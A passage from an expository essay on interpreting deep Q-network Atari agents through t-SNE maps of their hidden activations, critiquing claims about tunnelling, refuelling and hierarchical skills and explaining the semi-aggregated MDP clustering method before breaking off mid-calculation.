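The Space Invaders map probably contains a case of this too. Full and nearly cleared screens both have high values, but Mnih and colleagues place screenshots of the full screens at the top right of the figure and screenshots of the nearly cleared ones at the bottom left. This suggests that the two kinds of screen form separate groups. If so, the map groups states by both value and situation, and a reader cannot assume that the network represents the states in two red patches in the same way.

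*Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data* (2019) gives clearer examples from Demon Attack, in which the player shoots at waves of demons overhead. The researchers trained a DQN with the 2015 architecture and recorded 47,936 activation vectors over 130 games. On their t-SNE map, nearby dots tended to have similar V, as in Space Invaders. But they also marked three pairs of states that had similar values even though their raw activations were far apart. In one pair, a laser shot was about to destroy a demon and the cannon was moving towards the left end. In another, two new demons were appearing above the cannon while a closer one was already attacking.

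The paper's method compresses each activation vector to three numbers, chosen so that states with similar futures end up close together. It brought all three pairs together. The activation vectors therefore contained the information needed to match these states, but the DQN had not made the vectors themselves similar. Three chosen pairs cannot show how common this is.

### What the game contributes

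In Space Invaders the number of aliens falls steadily during each wave, and the picture shows this directly. Screens from the same phase of a wave look alike and lead to similar rewards, so a map made without any neural network might also group states by value. To find out how much the DQN adds, one can make the same kind of map from other descriptions of the same recorded states, keep the DQN's V for the colours, and compare:

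| Points on the map | What similar groups would mean |
|---|---|
| The four input pictures (28,224 pixel values) | The groups are visible on the screen |
| The console's memory (1,024 bits) | The groups exist in the state of the game |
| The last hidden layer of an untrained DQN | The architecture and the pictures are enough to produce them |

If the groups appear only on the trained network's map, learning is the likely explanation. Neither published Space Invaders map comes with such a comparison. The pixel map would be the most direct check on the screens that look different but lie close together, because it would measure how different they look.

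*Policy Distillation* (2015) trained one network on ten Atari games, using DQNs as teachers, and ran t-SNE on its first convolutional layer and its last fully connected layer. Comparing the two layers partly substitutes for a pixel map. The first layer's activations appeared specific to each game, possibly just because the games look so different. The last layer's activations were also game-specific but varied more within each game, and the paper says they "probably reflect output statistics". That explanation is plausible because the output layer is linear, so an action's value cannot vary within a game unless the activations do.

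### Trained and untrained networks

Even an untrained network's output can be used to predict a good deal about the state of the game. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used the source code of 22 games to find which bytes of memory hold variables such as object positions, score and lives. They passed game frames through various networks that each output 256 numbers per frame, and trained linear classifiers to predict the variables from those numbers. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions.

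On Space Invaders, always guessing the most common value scored 0.14, a convolutional network with random weights scored 0.41, and a network trained on the correct answers scored 0.75. The random network's score was therefore about 44% of the way from the guessing score to the trained score, and the average over all 22 games was similar.

The random network reached 0.58 for the score, clock, lives and similar displays, against 0.91 for the network trained on the answers. For the positions of small objects such as balls and missiles, it reached 0.19, barely above the 0.14 for guessing, while the trained network reached 0.66. A network thus seems to capture the phase of a game fairly well without training, so an untrained DQN's map might also group states by phase. Grouping that depends on where a missile is would be better evidence of learning. However, none of the networks that Anand and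 colleagues compared was a DQN, so the figures are only a guide to what a DQN's hidden layer contains.

McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) compared maps of trained and untrained networks in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, although their task was to pick up an object with a simulated robot gripper. They took the steps of three successful attempts, at most 40 actions each, reduced the network's 64 hidden activations to three dimensions with PCA, and coloured the points by the reward received. The reward comes from the simulator, so this avoids the circularity of colouring by V. States with similar rewards lay close together for a trained network that worked from camera images, but not for the same kind of network with random weights.

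That seems to favour learning, but another of their comparisons points the other way. They also trained a separate network to compress the camera images into short codes, without using reward, and fed those codes to a second type of agent. This agent's network organised states by reward even with random weights, and still did so when the weights were drawn in four other ways, so the grouping was already in the input. Atari screens are simpler than camera images and show things like the number of aliens quite plainly, so the grouping in the Space Invaders map could come from either learning or the input.

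The results of Anand and colleagues and of McInroe and colleagues are compatible, because a linear classifier can pick out information that accounts for little of the variation between states, whereas a PCA plot shows only the three directions with the most variation. t-SNE on 50 principal components can use more information than the PCA plot but may still miss some that a classifier would find, so we can't tell from either result what an untrained DQN's map of Space Invaders would look like.

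McInroe and colleagues also made plots at several stages of training. When the object was always in the same place, the image-based network's plot became organised between 5,000 and 10,000 attempts, about when the agent began to succeed. When the object's position varied, all the points collapsed into one before 5,000 attempts, and the agent never learned the task. A network that computes the same activations for every input must also give the same output for every input, so a map can reveal this kind of failure without a control experiment.

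In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) trained three policies for a simulated drone that collects cubes by moving left, forward or right. One policy almost always collected every cube, one had trained so briefly that it had learned nothing, and one had learned never to go left. They made a t-SNE map of camera views for each policy and tinted each view by the action the policy chose. Views with the same tint mostly clustered on the good policy's map and were scattered everywhere on the barely trained policy's map. The third map had no views tinted for "left".

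Readers can tell the policies apart on these maps mainly by the tints. The barely trained policy chose among the three actions with about equal probability whatever the camera image, so its tints would be scattered on any layout, however well organised the activations were. Counting the actions of the policy that never went left would have revealed its fault without a map. Luo and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't show how training changed the arrangement of the activations.

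Researchers outside reinforcement learning use the missing controls. *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models*, a brain-imaging study of video game players, compares its trained networks with an untrained network, a PCA of the raw pixels and a model that receives only the player's key presses. The first two controls would apply directly to DQN maps.

### Several networks on one map

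*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018), which collects agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, points out that a t-SNE map of hidden activations describes only one network, because every training run learns its own representation. Renumbering a DQN's hidden units and rearranging the output weights to match changes its activation vectors but not how it plays. In the two-unit example, the vector for the same screen moves from (3, 0) to (0, 3), a distance of 4.2. Two agents that play identically could therefore form separate islands on a joint map. Mnih and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared human and agent play, because they passed both sets of screens through one DQN.

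Such and colleagues instead put the console's memory states from all available runs on one map, using the same PCA and t-SNE settings that Baram and colleagues had used for activations. The memory has the same layout for every agent playing a given game. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which describes the standard software for testing agents on Atari games, notes that the console's 1,024 bits must hold a game's complete internal state, including positions, timers and health. Some cartridges added more memory.

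Such and colleagues use Seaquest as their example, with dots coloured by score. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, and ES, an evolutionary method, visited similar states, while Ape-X, a more powerful relative of the DQN, visited a distinct part of the map. This fits videos of the games, in which the A2C and ES agents dive to the bottom and shoot until they run out of oxygen. They also trained an image classifier to identify the algorithm from a single frame, and in Seaquest it mostly confused A2C, ES and a genetic algorithm with one another. Because the classifier doesn't use t-SNE, it is separate evidence that these agents play alike.

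A memory map shows where in the game each agent goes, but nothing about the agent's network. Its distances can also be odd, because a counter stored in ordinary binary changes all eight bits of its byte when it goes from 127 to 128, but only one when it goes from 128 to 129.

Such and colleagues made separate maps of the A2C and Ape-X agents' hidden layers in Seaquest. One cluster on the A2C map contains states where oxygen is running out, and one on the Ape-X map contains the moves the agent makes to surface and refill its oxygen. Readers can compare the two maps only by looking at the screenshots, because positions on one have no relation to positions on the other.

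The Model Zoo would also make the missing controls fairly easy to run. For each trained model, it includes 2,500 steps of play with the game frames, four-frame inputs, memory states and hidden activations. It also includes an untrained copy of each network that Such and colleagues trained themselves. The DQNs came from an earlier release that had only the final models, but anyone can create an untrained DQN by giving the same architecture random weights.

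## Reading the maps of Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman by hand

Mnih and colleagues coloured their Space Invaders map by V and printed screenshots around it. Zahavy and colleagues mapped three other games and tried to work out what each region contained, how the agent moved between regions, and what rules would describe its play.

### The viewer

The procedure has five steps: train a DQN, record it as it plays, run t-SNE on the activations, display the map, and analyse it manually. The last two steps use a custom viewer with the map on the left and the controls on the right. The user can colour the dots by a general measurement, such as V or the time at which the agent reached the state, or by a feature specific to the game. Clicking a dot shows the screen at that moment, and two buttons step forwards and backwards through the game from there.

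The user can also filter the map by the game-specific features, for example to show only states where the Seaquest submarine carries a diver. Zahavy and colleagues call these features "very powerful" but say their drawback is that they must be coded by hand. The features also influence what a user is likely to find, because the user can notice a split based on an uncoded property only by spotting it in the screenshots.

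Clicking a dot also displays the recorded gradient over the screen as a saliency map. A large gradient at a pixel means a tiny change in that pixel's brightness would shift the value estimate, but it doesn't show how the estimate would change if a whole object disappeared.

The arrows on the three-dimensional maps show how the agent moves between clusters. When a group of clusters had a clear entrance and exit, Zahavy and colleagues called it an option, or skill. If the skill always ended in the same place, they called it a landmark option.

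People drew the cluster boundaries by hand, and one ICML reviewer objected that these were not always obvious and that related states could be spread over several clusters. For example, in the draft's Seaquest map, Zahavy and colleagues listed clusters 5 to 7 as low in oxygen and 1 to 3 as high, but the reviewer pointed out that cluster 2 also seemed to contain low-oxygen states. The published paper lists clusters 4 to 10 as low, and cluster 3 and the unmarked areas as high, although each cluster number kept its meaning. Ben Zrihem and colleagues soon used an algorithm to find the clusters for Breakout and Pacman.

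### Breakout: a tunnel on the left

A good way to play Breakout is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the bricks, scoring quickly with no danger of the player losing it. Discounting makes this strategy even more attractive because the points come close together. The hand-coded features for Breakout were the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks, and a tunnel flag that is on when at least one column is clear.

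Zahavy and colleagues marked nine clusters on the Breakout map. The agent digs its tunnel, always on the left, in clusters 1 to 3. The ball is heading for the tunnel in cluster 1, on the right of the screen in cluster 2, and coming back from the tunnel in cluster 3. V rises as the bricks in the tunnel disappear and peaks when the tunnel opens. The agent then moves to clusters 4 to 7, with the ball above the bricks in 4 and 6 and below them in 5. Clusters 8 and 9 contain the ends and beginnings of games.

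Once the agent enters clusters 1 to 3, it doesn't leave them until it has finished the tunnel. On the three-dimensional map, every transition from these clusters into clusters 4 to 7 passes through a single point. Zahavy and colleagues therefore call the digging a landmark option and describe the policy as hierarchical, with the agent first carving the tunnel and then keeping the ball above the bricks as long as possible.

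The rules of the game account for part of this pattern. Bricks don't come back until the player clears the screen, and the ball normally can't get above the wall without a gap, so any player who gets the ball up there moves from one kind of state to the other and can't return to an intact wall before then. The single exit also shows that the agent makes the gap in the same place every time, which the rules don't require. That finding depends on fewer events than the size of the map suggests. If games lasted up to five minutes, 120,000 states would contain 27 or more games, with perhaps one or two finished tunnels in each.

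### Does the agent aim for tunnels?

"Carve a tunnel" could describe an aim or a habit. An agent that aims to carve a tunnel would take advantage of a half-finished one anywhere in the wall, while an agent acting out of habit would keep sending the ball to its usual spot.

Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, wrote a copy of Breakout in which they could set up any board. They tested two agents trained with PPO rather than DQN, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. Each test board had a tunnel with one brick left in it, and they ran 30 trials for every brick position. The median time to remove the last brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agents sent the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. The less trained agent preferred the right side, and the other preferred the centre column. The researchers rejected the idea that these agents exploit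 tunnels in general.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used the same software to examine saliency maps of an agent trained with A2C. The maps showed high saliency around a tunnel, which looks like evidence of aiming, but the researchers concluded that this saliency depended heavily on location. The tunnel became less salient when they shifted the whole wall left and more salient when they shifted it right. Mirroring the picture didn't move the pattern to the new side.

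Neither group tested a DQN. Still, the DQN's tunnel was always on the left, which is consistent with habit, and the map can't rule habit out because it contains only boards the agent made itself. One could test whether the agent aims for a tunnel by starting it on a board with a nearly finished one on the right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also describes versions of Breakout in which the ball drifts sideways or gravity pulls on it. An agent that relied on familiar bounces would probably miss its tunnel in those versions.

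*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) gives the reading some independent support on a narrower point. It reports that a strong Breakout agent switched into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, and that the chosen spot stayed salient until the tunnel was complete. This resembles the clear beginning and end that Zahavy and colleagues found, though the 2017 paper considers it unclear how such agents represent tunnelling.

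Colouring the Breakout map by time showed that the agent repeatedly returned to the same states with only a few bricks left, as the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them. A t-SNE map is good for finding such loops because it places similar states together even when they occurred minutes apart. Foley and colleagues saw something similar in their more trained agent, which sometimes hit the ball straight up and down from the centre of the paddle without making progress. Discounting probably contributes, because a brick that takes 400 steps to hit is worth only about 0.02 at γ = 0.99, so the action values give the agent almost no reason to prefer one paddle position over another.

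### The emulator-bug cluster

Cluster 7 is the best evidence in the paper that the network groups states by more than their appearance. A bug in the Atari emulator sometimes lets the ball pass through a tunnel that still has bricks in it. The resulting states form cluster 7, where V is as high as in the other clusters the agent reaches after tunnelling. Zahavy and colleagues infer that the network learns a representation based on the game's dynamics and not only on the pixels.

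The researchers' own tunnel feature makes this more persuasive. The feature requires a clear column, so it should be off when the ball has slipped through an unfinished tunnel, and sorting the states by it would put cluster 7 with the digging phase. The network's values put cluster 7 with the finished tunnels, where the reward is. The researchers could hardly have written a feature for a bug they didn't know about, so the map also led them to something they weren't looking for.

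The high value may have a simpler explanation, though. The ball is visible above the wall, and a ball above the wall usually scores several points soon, however it got there. A network that had learned only this would give cluster 7 a high V without representing anything about the bug. The separate cluster could come from the unusual brick pattern, or from a few long runs of consecutive frames that t-SNE kept together.

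To test whether the network represents the bug as a separate situation, one could take a state from the digging phase, move the ball above the wall in all four input frames, and see how V and the activation vector change. If V jumps to the level of cluster 7, the ball's position is enough to explain the cluster's high value. One should also count how many games contribute states to the cluster. Even on the simplest explanation, the network gives very different values to two screens that differ by a few pixels, and the difference in value matches the reward that follows. That is an achievement for a network trained from pixels, but a smaller one than representing the bug separately would be.

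### Seaquest: oxygen, divers and refuelling

In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots sharks and enemy submarines and picks up divers before its oxygen runs out. Surfacing with at least one diver refills the oxygen, but the player loses a life by surfacing with none. The player earns a large bonus only by surfacing with six. According to Zahavy and colleagues, the DQN scored about 5,000 points and human experts about 100,000. They attribute the gap to reward clipping, which shrinks the bonus, and to the long delay before the player earns points for divers, compared with the immediate points for shooting an enemy.

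The Seaquest map splits mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carries a diver. Some smaller clusters correspond to details of the display. The oxygen bar flickers in clusters 4 and 7, and three other clusters each hold a different stage of losing the submarine, when it turns black and white, when drops replace it, and when it vanishes.

Filtering by the hand-coded features showed that the agent never entered the bottom third of the screen and never carried more than two divers, so it never experienced the six-diver bonus. Zahavy and colleagues describe its policy as killing as many enemies as possible while avoiding their shots. When it has no diver and its oxygen is running low, it rises close to the surface and keeps shooting there, but it has learned not to surface completely.

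When the agent has a diver on board, it follows what Zahavy and colleagues call a refuelling skill. It enters this skill in one of two zones, depending on how much oxygen is left when it picks up the diver. It keeps shooting until the oxygen reaches a critical level and then ascends. All the transitions from the low-oxygen cluster lead through one exit cluster to the refuelling area. This area looks like a rainbow on the map coloured by oxygen because the tank fills so fast. The agent hasn't learned the skill perfectly, since in another refuelling area it surfaces before it has used up its oxygen.

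V follows the oxygen level and the number of enemies closely, but it does not rise when a diver is on board or when the submarine is close to refuelling. With a full tank, this need not be an error, because the refill may be half a minute away and is then discounted so heavily that a diver would hardly change even a perfect estimate. With an almost empty tank, having a diver determines whether the player gets a refill or loses a life, so V should be clearly higher with one than without. Zahavy and colleagues don't report this comparison separately, but their remark about states close to refuelling suggests that the estimates are poor there.

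The map also separates states with a diver from states without one, even though their values are similar. Near the surface, "up" refills the oxygen tank if the submarine has a diver and loses a life if it doesn't, so an accurate network must output different values for that action and therefore needs different activation vectors. In deeper water, the states may separate simply because the screen shows the collected diver and the submarine keeps it for long stretches of play.

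Another method gives a similar picture of what matters in Seaquest. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) generated artificial screens for an agent trained with another learning algorithm, ACKTR, searching for situations that could lead to a high or a low score. The screens showed low oxygen or enemies close by. Atrey and colleagues report in their survey that the same group also looked at screens that maximised the value of single actions and suspected that their agent had not learned it needed to surface. When they ran the agent, most of its deaths were from suffocation. Counting causes of death would also be a good check on the Technion reading, since an agent that won't surface without a diver should suffocate often.

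### Shooting at divers

Zahavy and colleagues also conclude from saliency maps that the Seaquest agent did not understand the concept of collecting a diver and sometimes treats divers as enemies. They show three screens with a diver. In the first, the diver is salient and the agent is shooting at it. In the second, both the diver and an enemy are salient, and in the third the diver isn't. One ICML reviewer could not tell which object was the diver and which was the enemy.

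Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims that 11 papers based on saliency maps of game-playing agents, and found that only three of the claims came with further experiments. Neither of the two claims from the Technion paper did. They singled out the diver claim as unfalsifiable, because it is unclear what observation could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" a diver.

The narrower claim that the agent treats divers as enemies could be tested by placing a diver, an enemy or nothing at the same spot in front of the submarine and comparing the network's values for firing. If the claim is right, the values should be similar for the diver and the enemy, and lower for the empty spot. Three chosen screens can't even show how often the agent shoots at divers.

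### Pacman: a fixed route

The Pacman maze has a bonus brick in each corner. Eating one makes the two ghosts harmless for a short time. The map divided cleanly when coloured by the number of bricks left, and the states in each cluster had the same pattern of remaining bricks and the same agent location.

The agent collects the bonus bricks in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. A histogram of the collection times shows that it collects each one at a characteristic time. When few bricks are left, it hides in the top-left corner to avoid the ghosts (cluster 8). Clusters 7 and 9 contain the ends of games. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned a location-based policy that aims for the bonus bricks while avoiding the ghosts.

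If the agent takes nearly the same route in every game, its location, the remaining bricks and the elapsed time all change together. The map then can't show which of them the agent responds to, or whether the bonus bricks attract it or just lie on its route. The agent isn't replaying a fixed sequence of joystick moves, because its occasional random actions would soon put the sequence out of step with the game. But it could have learned a fixed response to each familiar position.

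Atrey and colleagues' survey describes an experiment on this question in Ms. Pac-Man, a related game. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their agent was memorising positions, so they added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its earlier moves. The Technion agent is a different network playing a different version of the game, but the same test would suit it well.

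Cluster 10 contains the states in which the bonus box is visible, and V is low there. The published paper attributes this to reward clipping. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) write in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping can lead to qualitatively different behaviour. One of their examples is a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, which can be worth 1,600 points but counts as 1 after clipping.

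Clipping explains why the box doesn't raise V much, but not why V is lower than in other clusters, since the box still gives a reward of 1. The box may tend to appear when few bricks are left nearby, or the agent may rarely reach it in time. Comparing these states with others with the same number of bricks left would show whether the box affects V.

### Using the maps to find faults

The first and last states of a game need special handling in a DQN. In the first states, the program fills the gaps in the input with zeros. In the last, there is no next state, so the training target contains no future value. Zahavy and colleagues coloured these states on maps of several games to see whether this handling worked.

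All the terminal states fell into one zone, which they took as a success. It is unclear how this fits the Pacman map, where two separately numbered clusters contain endings, unless those clusters are adjacent. The draft also suggested setting the target to zero if the next state is terminal. An ICML reviewer asked whether DQNs already did that, and the published paper omits the suggestion.

The initial states fell into small separate zones, and Zahavy and colleagues report that the network gave them wrong values. They propose filling the gaps with copies of the first frame instead of zeros. The separate zones are unsurprising because no other inputs contain blank frames, and an untrained network would probably separate them too. The wrong values are the more serious finding, but another reviewer asked how anyone could tell they were wrong, and the published paper gives no calculation to show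 it.

The recordings could be used to test this. Only the first three decisions of a game involve blank frames, and they take a fifth of a second, in which the agent can hardly score. V in the first state should therefore be about 0.99³ ≈ 0.97 times V three decisions later. A large departure from this ratio would confirm the error. The error would probably have little effect, because no transition leads into the first state of a game, so its value never enters the target of another state. It could affect the rest of the game only through the weights that all states share.

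Zahavy and colleagues also suspected that the network relied on the score digits, which are all that distinguishes Breakout's second screen from its first. They proposed training an agent without those pixels but did not do it. Later agents have mastered both screens. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) lists scores of up to 864, the game's maximum, for MuZero and for R2D2, a descendant of the DQN.

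### What came from the map

Most of the findings combine the layout of the map with information that people added to it.

| Finding | Contribution of the map | Contribution of features and frames |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: tunnel on the left, then ball above the wall | Groups of states with one crossing point | Brick count, ball position, screenshots |
| Breakout: loops with few bricks left | Repeated states lie together | Colouring by time |
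| Breakout: emulator bug | A separate group with high V | Screenshots that reveal the unfinished tunnel |
| Seaquest: at most two divers, never the bottom third | None needed | Diver count and depth |
| Seaquest: refuelling | Two entries and one exit | Oxygen level, diver count |
| Pacman: order of the bonus bricks | Groups with the same brick pattern | Histogram of collection times |
| Pacman: low value of the bonus box | A separate group with low V | Bonus-box feature |

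The diver count, the depth and the order of the bonus bricks could have come from the recordings without t-SNE. The map helped most in finding the Breakout loops and the emulator bug, where it grouped states that nobody had thought to compare. For the skills, it suggested where to look for entries and exits, but a table of transitions between feature values (with and without a diver, tunnel open or closed) might have revealed the same ones.

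### Does a hierarchy explain the DQN's success?

In their abstract, Zahavy and colleagues conclude from the three maps that DQNs "aggregate the state space in a hierarchical fashion", and that this explains their success. They observe that similar screens can require opposite actions, as when the submarine surfaces with or without a diver. A function that changes smoothly with the picture would handle such cases badly. The DQN maps the states to different regions of its activation space and can learn a specific policy for each. Researchers had mostly built such groupings and skills by hand, but Zahavy and colleagues argue that the network found them automatically.

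The part about separate regions is correct, but the separation is more a result of good play than an explanation of it. As with the diver near the surface, two states with different best actions need different activation vectors, so any network of this design that plays well will separate them. An explanation would have to show how the earlier layers do this from a few pixels, which the maps of the last layer don't show.

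The skills are also hard to interpret because a DQN chooses only one action at a time. If it digs at the same spot for half a minute, it is choosing an action at each screen that continues the digging. "Skill" can still describe this behaviour accurately and usefully, but the arrows on the map don't show a hierarchy inside the network.

To support a claim about the cause of success, the paper would also need an agent that lacks the structure and plays worse. It has no such agent, and none of the controls discussed for Space Invaders, such as an untrained network. The closest comparison is between its own games, and it does not support the claim. The Seaquest map has clusters and a refuelling skill with a clear exit, yet that agent scored about a twentieth of what human experts did. Its hierarchy may have been poorer than the one in Breakout, but we can't check this without a measure of how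 hierarchical a map is.

Zahavy and colleagues propose training a classifier to assign states to clusters and learning a separate control rule for each cluster, which would help test the claim. If the grouping explains a DQN's success, simple rules within the clusters should play almost as well as the full network. They did not run this experiment, and one ICML reviewer would have preferred to see the paper's suggestions "actually implemented and tested". Another found the results convincing as an account of how these three agents play, and thought the viewing tool could save time over watching many replays.

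## Building a semi-aggregated MDP from clusters

Baram and colleagues call reading the maps by hand "a tedious process", and the semi-aggregated MDP (SAMDP) automates most of it. An algorithm groups the recorded states into 15 to 25 clusters, treats every move from one cluster to another as a skill, and estimates from the recording how long each skill lasts, what reward it earns and how often the agent uses it. The resulting graph fits on one page, with a node for each cluster and an arrow for each common skill.

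With 120,000 recorded states, an average cluster contains 4,800 to 8,000 states, or five to nine minutes of play. The procedure uses no diver counts or brick patterns and works the same way for every game. A person still has to interpret each cluster from the finished graph.

### Three numbers per state

The algorithm clusters states by their two t-SNE coordinates and the DQN's value estimate V. Zahavy and colleagues normalise each of these three numbers to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They also tried other normalisations and clustering the 512 activations directly, but preferred this version because it was fast and gave "nice results".

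After normalisation, V supplies a third of the total variance, so a difference of two standard deviations in V counts as much as the same difference along one axis of the map. States in the same cluster will therefore tend to have similar values partly because V was an input, which matters when judging how well the model's values fit the agent's.

Normalising also rescales the two axes of the map separately. The t-SNE objective depends only on the distances between dots, so the map's orientation is arbitrary. Normalising squeezes a long, narrow map that lies along one axis until it is as wide as it is high, but the same map would keep its shape if it lay diagonally. The clusters could therefore depend on the orientation, although the effect is small for a roughly round map. Dividing both coordinates by the same number would avoid the problem.

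### K-means with a time window

K-means divides points into a chosen number of clusters, K. It starts with K centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It does not use the order in which the agent visited the states, so consecutive frames near the border between two clusters can alternate between them, and each switch would count as a skill lasting a fraction of a second.

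The Technion group changed the assignment step. To assign the state at time t, their version also looks at the w states before it and the w states after it in the same game, and picks the centre μ with the smallest sum

Σ ‖xⱼ − μ‖², for j from t − w to t + w

Suppose each state has one coordinate instead of three, the centres are at 0 and 10, and five successive states are at 1, 2, 6, 2 and 1. Ordinary K-means puts the middle state in the cluster around 10, because 6 is closer to 10 than to 0. With w = 1, the window around the middle state contains 2, 6 and 2. The sum of squared distances is 44 to the centre at 0 and 144 to the centre at 10, so the middle state goes in the cluster around 0 with its neighbours.

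For any w, the sum equals 2w + 1 times the squared distance from μ to the average of the window, plus a term that is the same for every centre. The rule therefore smooths the agent's path with a moving average and assigns each smoothed point to the nearest centre. At w = 7, the largest setting tested, the average covers 15 states, or one second of play. This mostly removes quick events such as a bounce or a shot, which makes phases of play easier to find but fast reactions harder to study.

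The published algorithm still computes each centre as the mean of the unsmoothed points. Ordinary K-means always converges because its assignment and update steps both reduce the same sum of squares. With the window, the two steps no longer reduce the same quantity, so convergence is not guaranteed. This is probably a minor problem in practice, since one can stop after a fixed number of iterations and compare the results. Ben Zrihem and colleagues ran the algorithm for 160 iterations and kept the model with the lowest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the moves between clusters are.

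Baram and colleagues describe two other ways of taking time into account. One leaves out the window and adds a penalty to the squared distance in the assignment step. The penalty is proportional to the entropy that the model would gain if the point moved to that cluster, so a point may join a slightly more distant cluster if this makes the transitions more predictable. The other is agglomerative clustering, which starts with many small clusters and keeps merging pairs. The cost of merging clusters A and B is

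(1 − λ) · (mean distance between points of A and points of B) + λ · (change in entropy from the merger)

Only distances count when λ = 0. When λ = 1, only entropy counts, so a trivial model with a single cluster is perfect because it has no transitions to predict. The two penalties therefore need careful weighting. The Atari results use the time window.

The shape of the t-SNE map causes a problem for all of these methods. K-means produces compact clusters around a centre, but t-SNE often draws a continuous stretch of play as a long curved string. K-means cuts the string into pieces, and the cuts become the starts and ends of skills. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that clustering artefacts affect the skills they find, and suggest spectral clustering, which follows chains of neighbouring points, as an alternative. By 2017 the group had also tried spectral clustering, but the published graphs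 still came from K-means.

### Skills defined by where they end

Each skill in the SAMDP has a start cluster i and a different end cluster j. It begins when the agent enters i and lasts until the agent leaves for j. With 20 clusters there are 380 possible skills, most of which never occur. The definition of a skill also includes a policy, but the SAMDP is built without inferring that policy, so it doesn't describe which joystick moves take the agent from i to j.

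This differs from the usual definition of a skill, under which the same skill can end in different places. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which introduced the term "option", uses the example of a small world of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room has two options, one for each hallway leading out of it. An option can start anywhere in the room, and its policy takes the shortest path to its hallway. The agent's steps go astray a third of the time, so it sometimes ends up in the wrong hallway. Even then it has carried out the same option, and the model of that option gives a probability for each hallway.

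In an SAMDP, the two outcomes would be two different skills. A skill's name includes its destination, so one can name it only after the agent has left the cluster. As Zahavy and colleagues point out, each skill therefore leads to its end cluster with probability 1 by definition, and all the uncertainty is in the agent's choice of skill. If the agent leaves cluster i for cluster j in 30% of cases, the model represents this as a policy that picks skill (i, j) 30% of the time.

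But the agent may not have chosen the transition. It may have been trying to stay alive when a shot hit it, or one of its random moves may have sent the ball the wrong way. A 0.3 next to an arrow is the frequency of that transition. Calling the number a policy is harmless as long as readers don't take it for the agent's decision.

The four-room example also shows how skills speed up planning. Sutton and colleagues computed the value of every square by working backwards from a goal in one of the hallways. With single steps, correct values spread by one square per round of computation, but with the hallway options they covered the adjoining rooms after one round and every room after two. A graph of 20 clusters helps a human reader in a similar way, because a game that takes thousands of decisions may take only a few dozen moves on the graph.

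### Estimating lengths, rewards and frequencies

The next step is to compute three numbers for each skill from the recording. The length k(i, j) is the average number of states the agent visits between entering i and leaving for j. The reward R(i, j) is the average discounted reward the agent collects on the way, computed with the formula for skills in an SMDP and the DQN's own discount factor of 0.99. The rewards must be the clipped ones used to train the network, so that R is comparable with V. The probability P(i, j) is the share of visits to i that end with a move to j.

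Two clean-up rules follow. The first ignores visits that are too short, which Baram and colleagues call flicker. Zahavy and colleagues set the limit at two steps. Without this rule, a single stray frame in the middle of a 40-step stay would split it into two stays of about 20 steps and add two spurious transitions. The time window removes most flicker, and this rule handles the rest.

The other rule deletes every transition with a probability below 0.1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but it can remove events that matter. Suppose the agent loses its last life in 9% of its visits to a cluster. The rule deletes that arrow, and if the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1, the agent in the model never loses its last life there. Someone looking for the agent's weaknesses would probably care more about that arrow than about most of the others.

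Most clusters have more than one exit, partly because the agent sometimes moves at random and partly because a cluster can contain several situations that lead to different places. The model records only how often each exit occurred, so it does not distinguish between these causes.

### The value of a cluster

Once the skills have lengths, rewards and probabilities, each cluster has a value, which is the discounted reward to expect after entering it. Take the skill from i to j. It earns R(i, j), and after k(i, j) steps the agent is in cluster j, whose value counts for γ^k(i, j) of its full amount. Averaging over the exits gives

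V(i) = Σⱼ P(i, j) · ( R(i, j) + γ^k(i, j) · V(j) )

If a game ends in cluster i, the ending is an exit with a reward and no value afterwards. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy over skills, and both Sutton and colleagues and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* have versions of it. Two abbreviations make it shorter:

r(i) = Σⱼ P(i, j) · R(i, j)

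G(i, j) = P(i, j) · γ^k(i, j)

Here r(i) is the average reward from one skill, and G(i, j) is the probability of a move shrunk by the time it takes. With V and r as lists of numbers and G as a matrix, the equation becomes V = r + GV. Moving GV to the left gives (I − G)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − G)⁻¹ r

An invented model with two clusters, A and B, shows how this works. The rewards are already discounted to the moment of entry:

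| From | To | Probability | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.9 | 40 | 5 |
| A | end of game | 0.1 | | 2 |
| B | A | 0.6 | 30 | 10 |
| B | end of game | 0.4 | | 15 |

The average rewards are r(A) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 and r(B) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12. Since 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.669 and 0.99³⁰ is about 0.740, G(A, B) is 0.602 and G(B, A) is 0.444. The two equations are

V(A) = 4.7 + 0.602 · V(B)

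V(B) = 12 + 0.444 · V(A)

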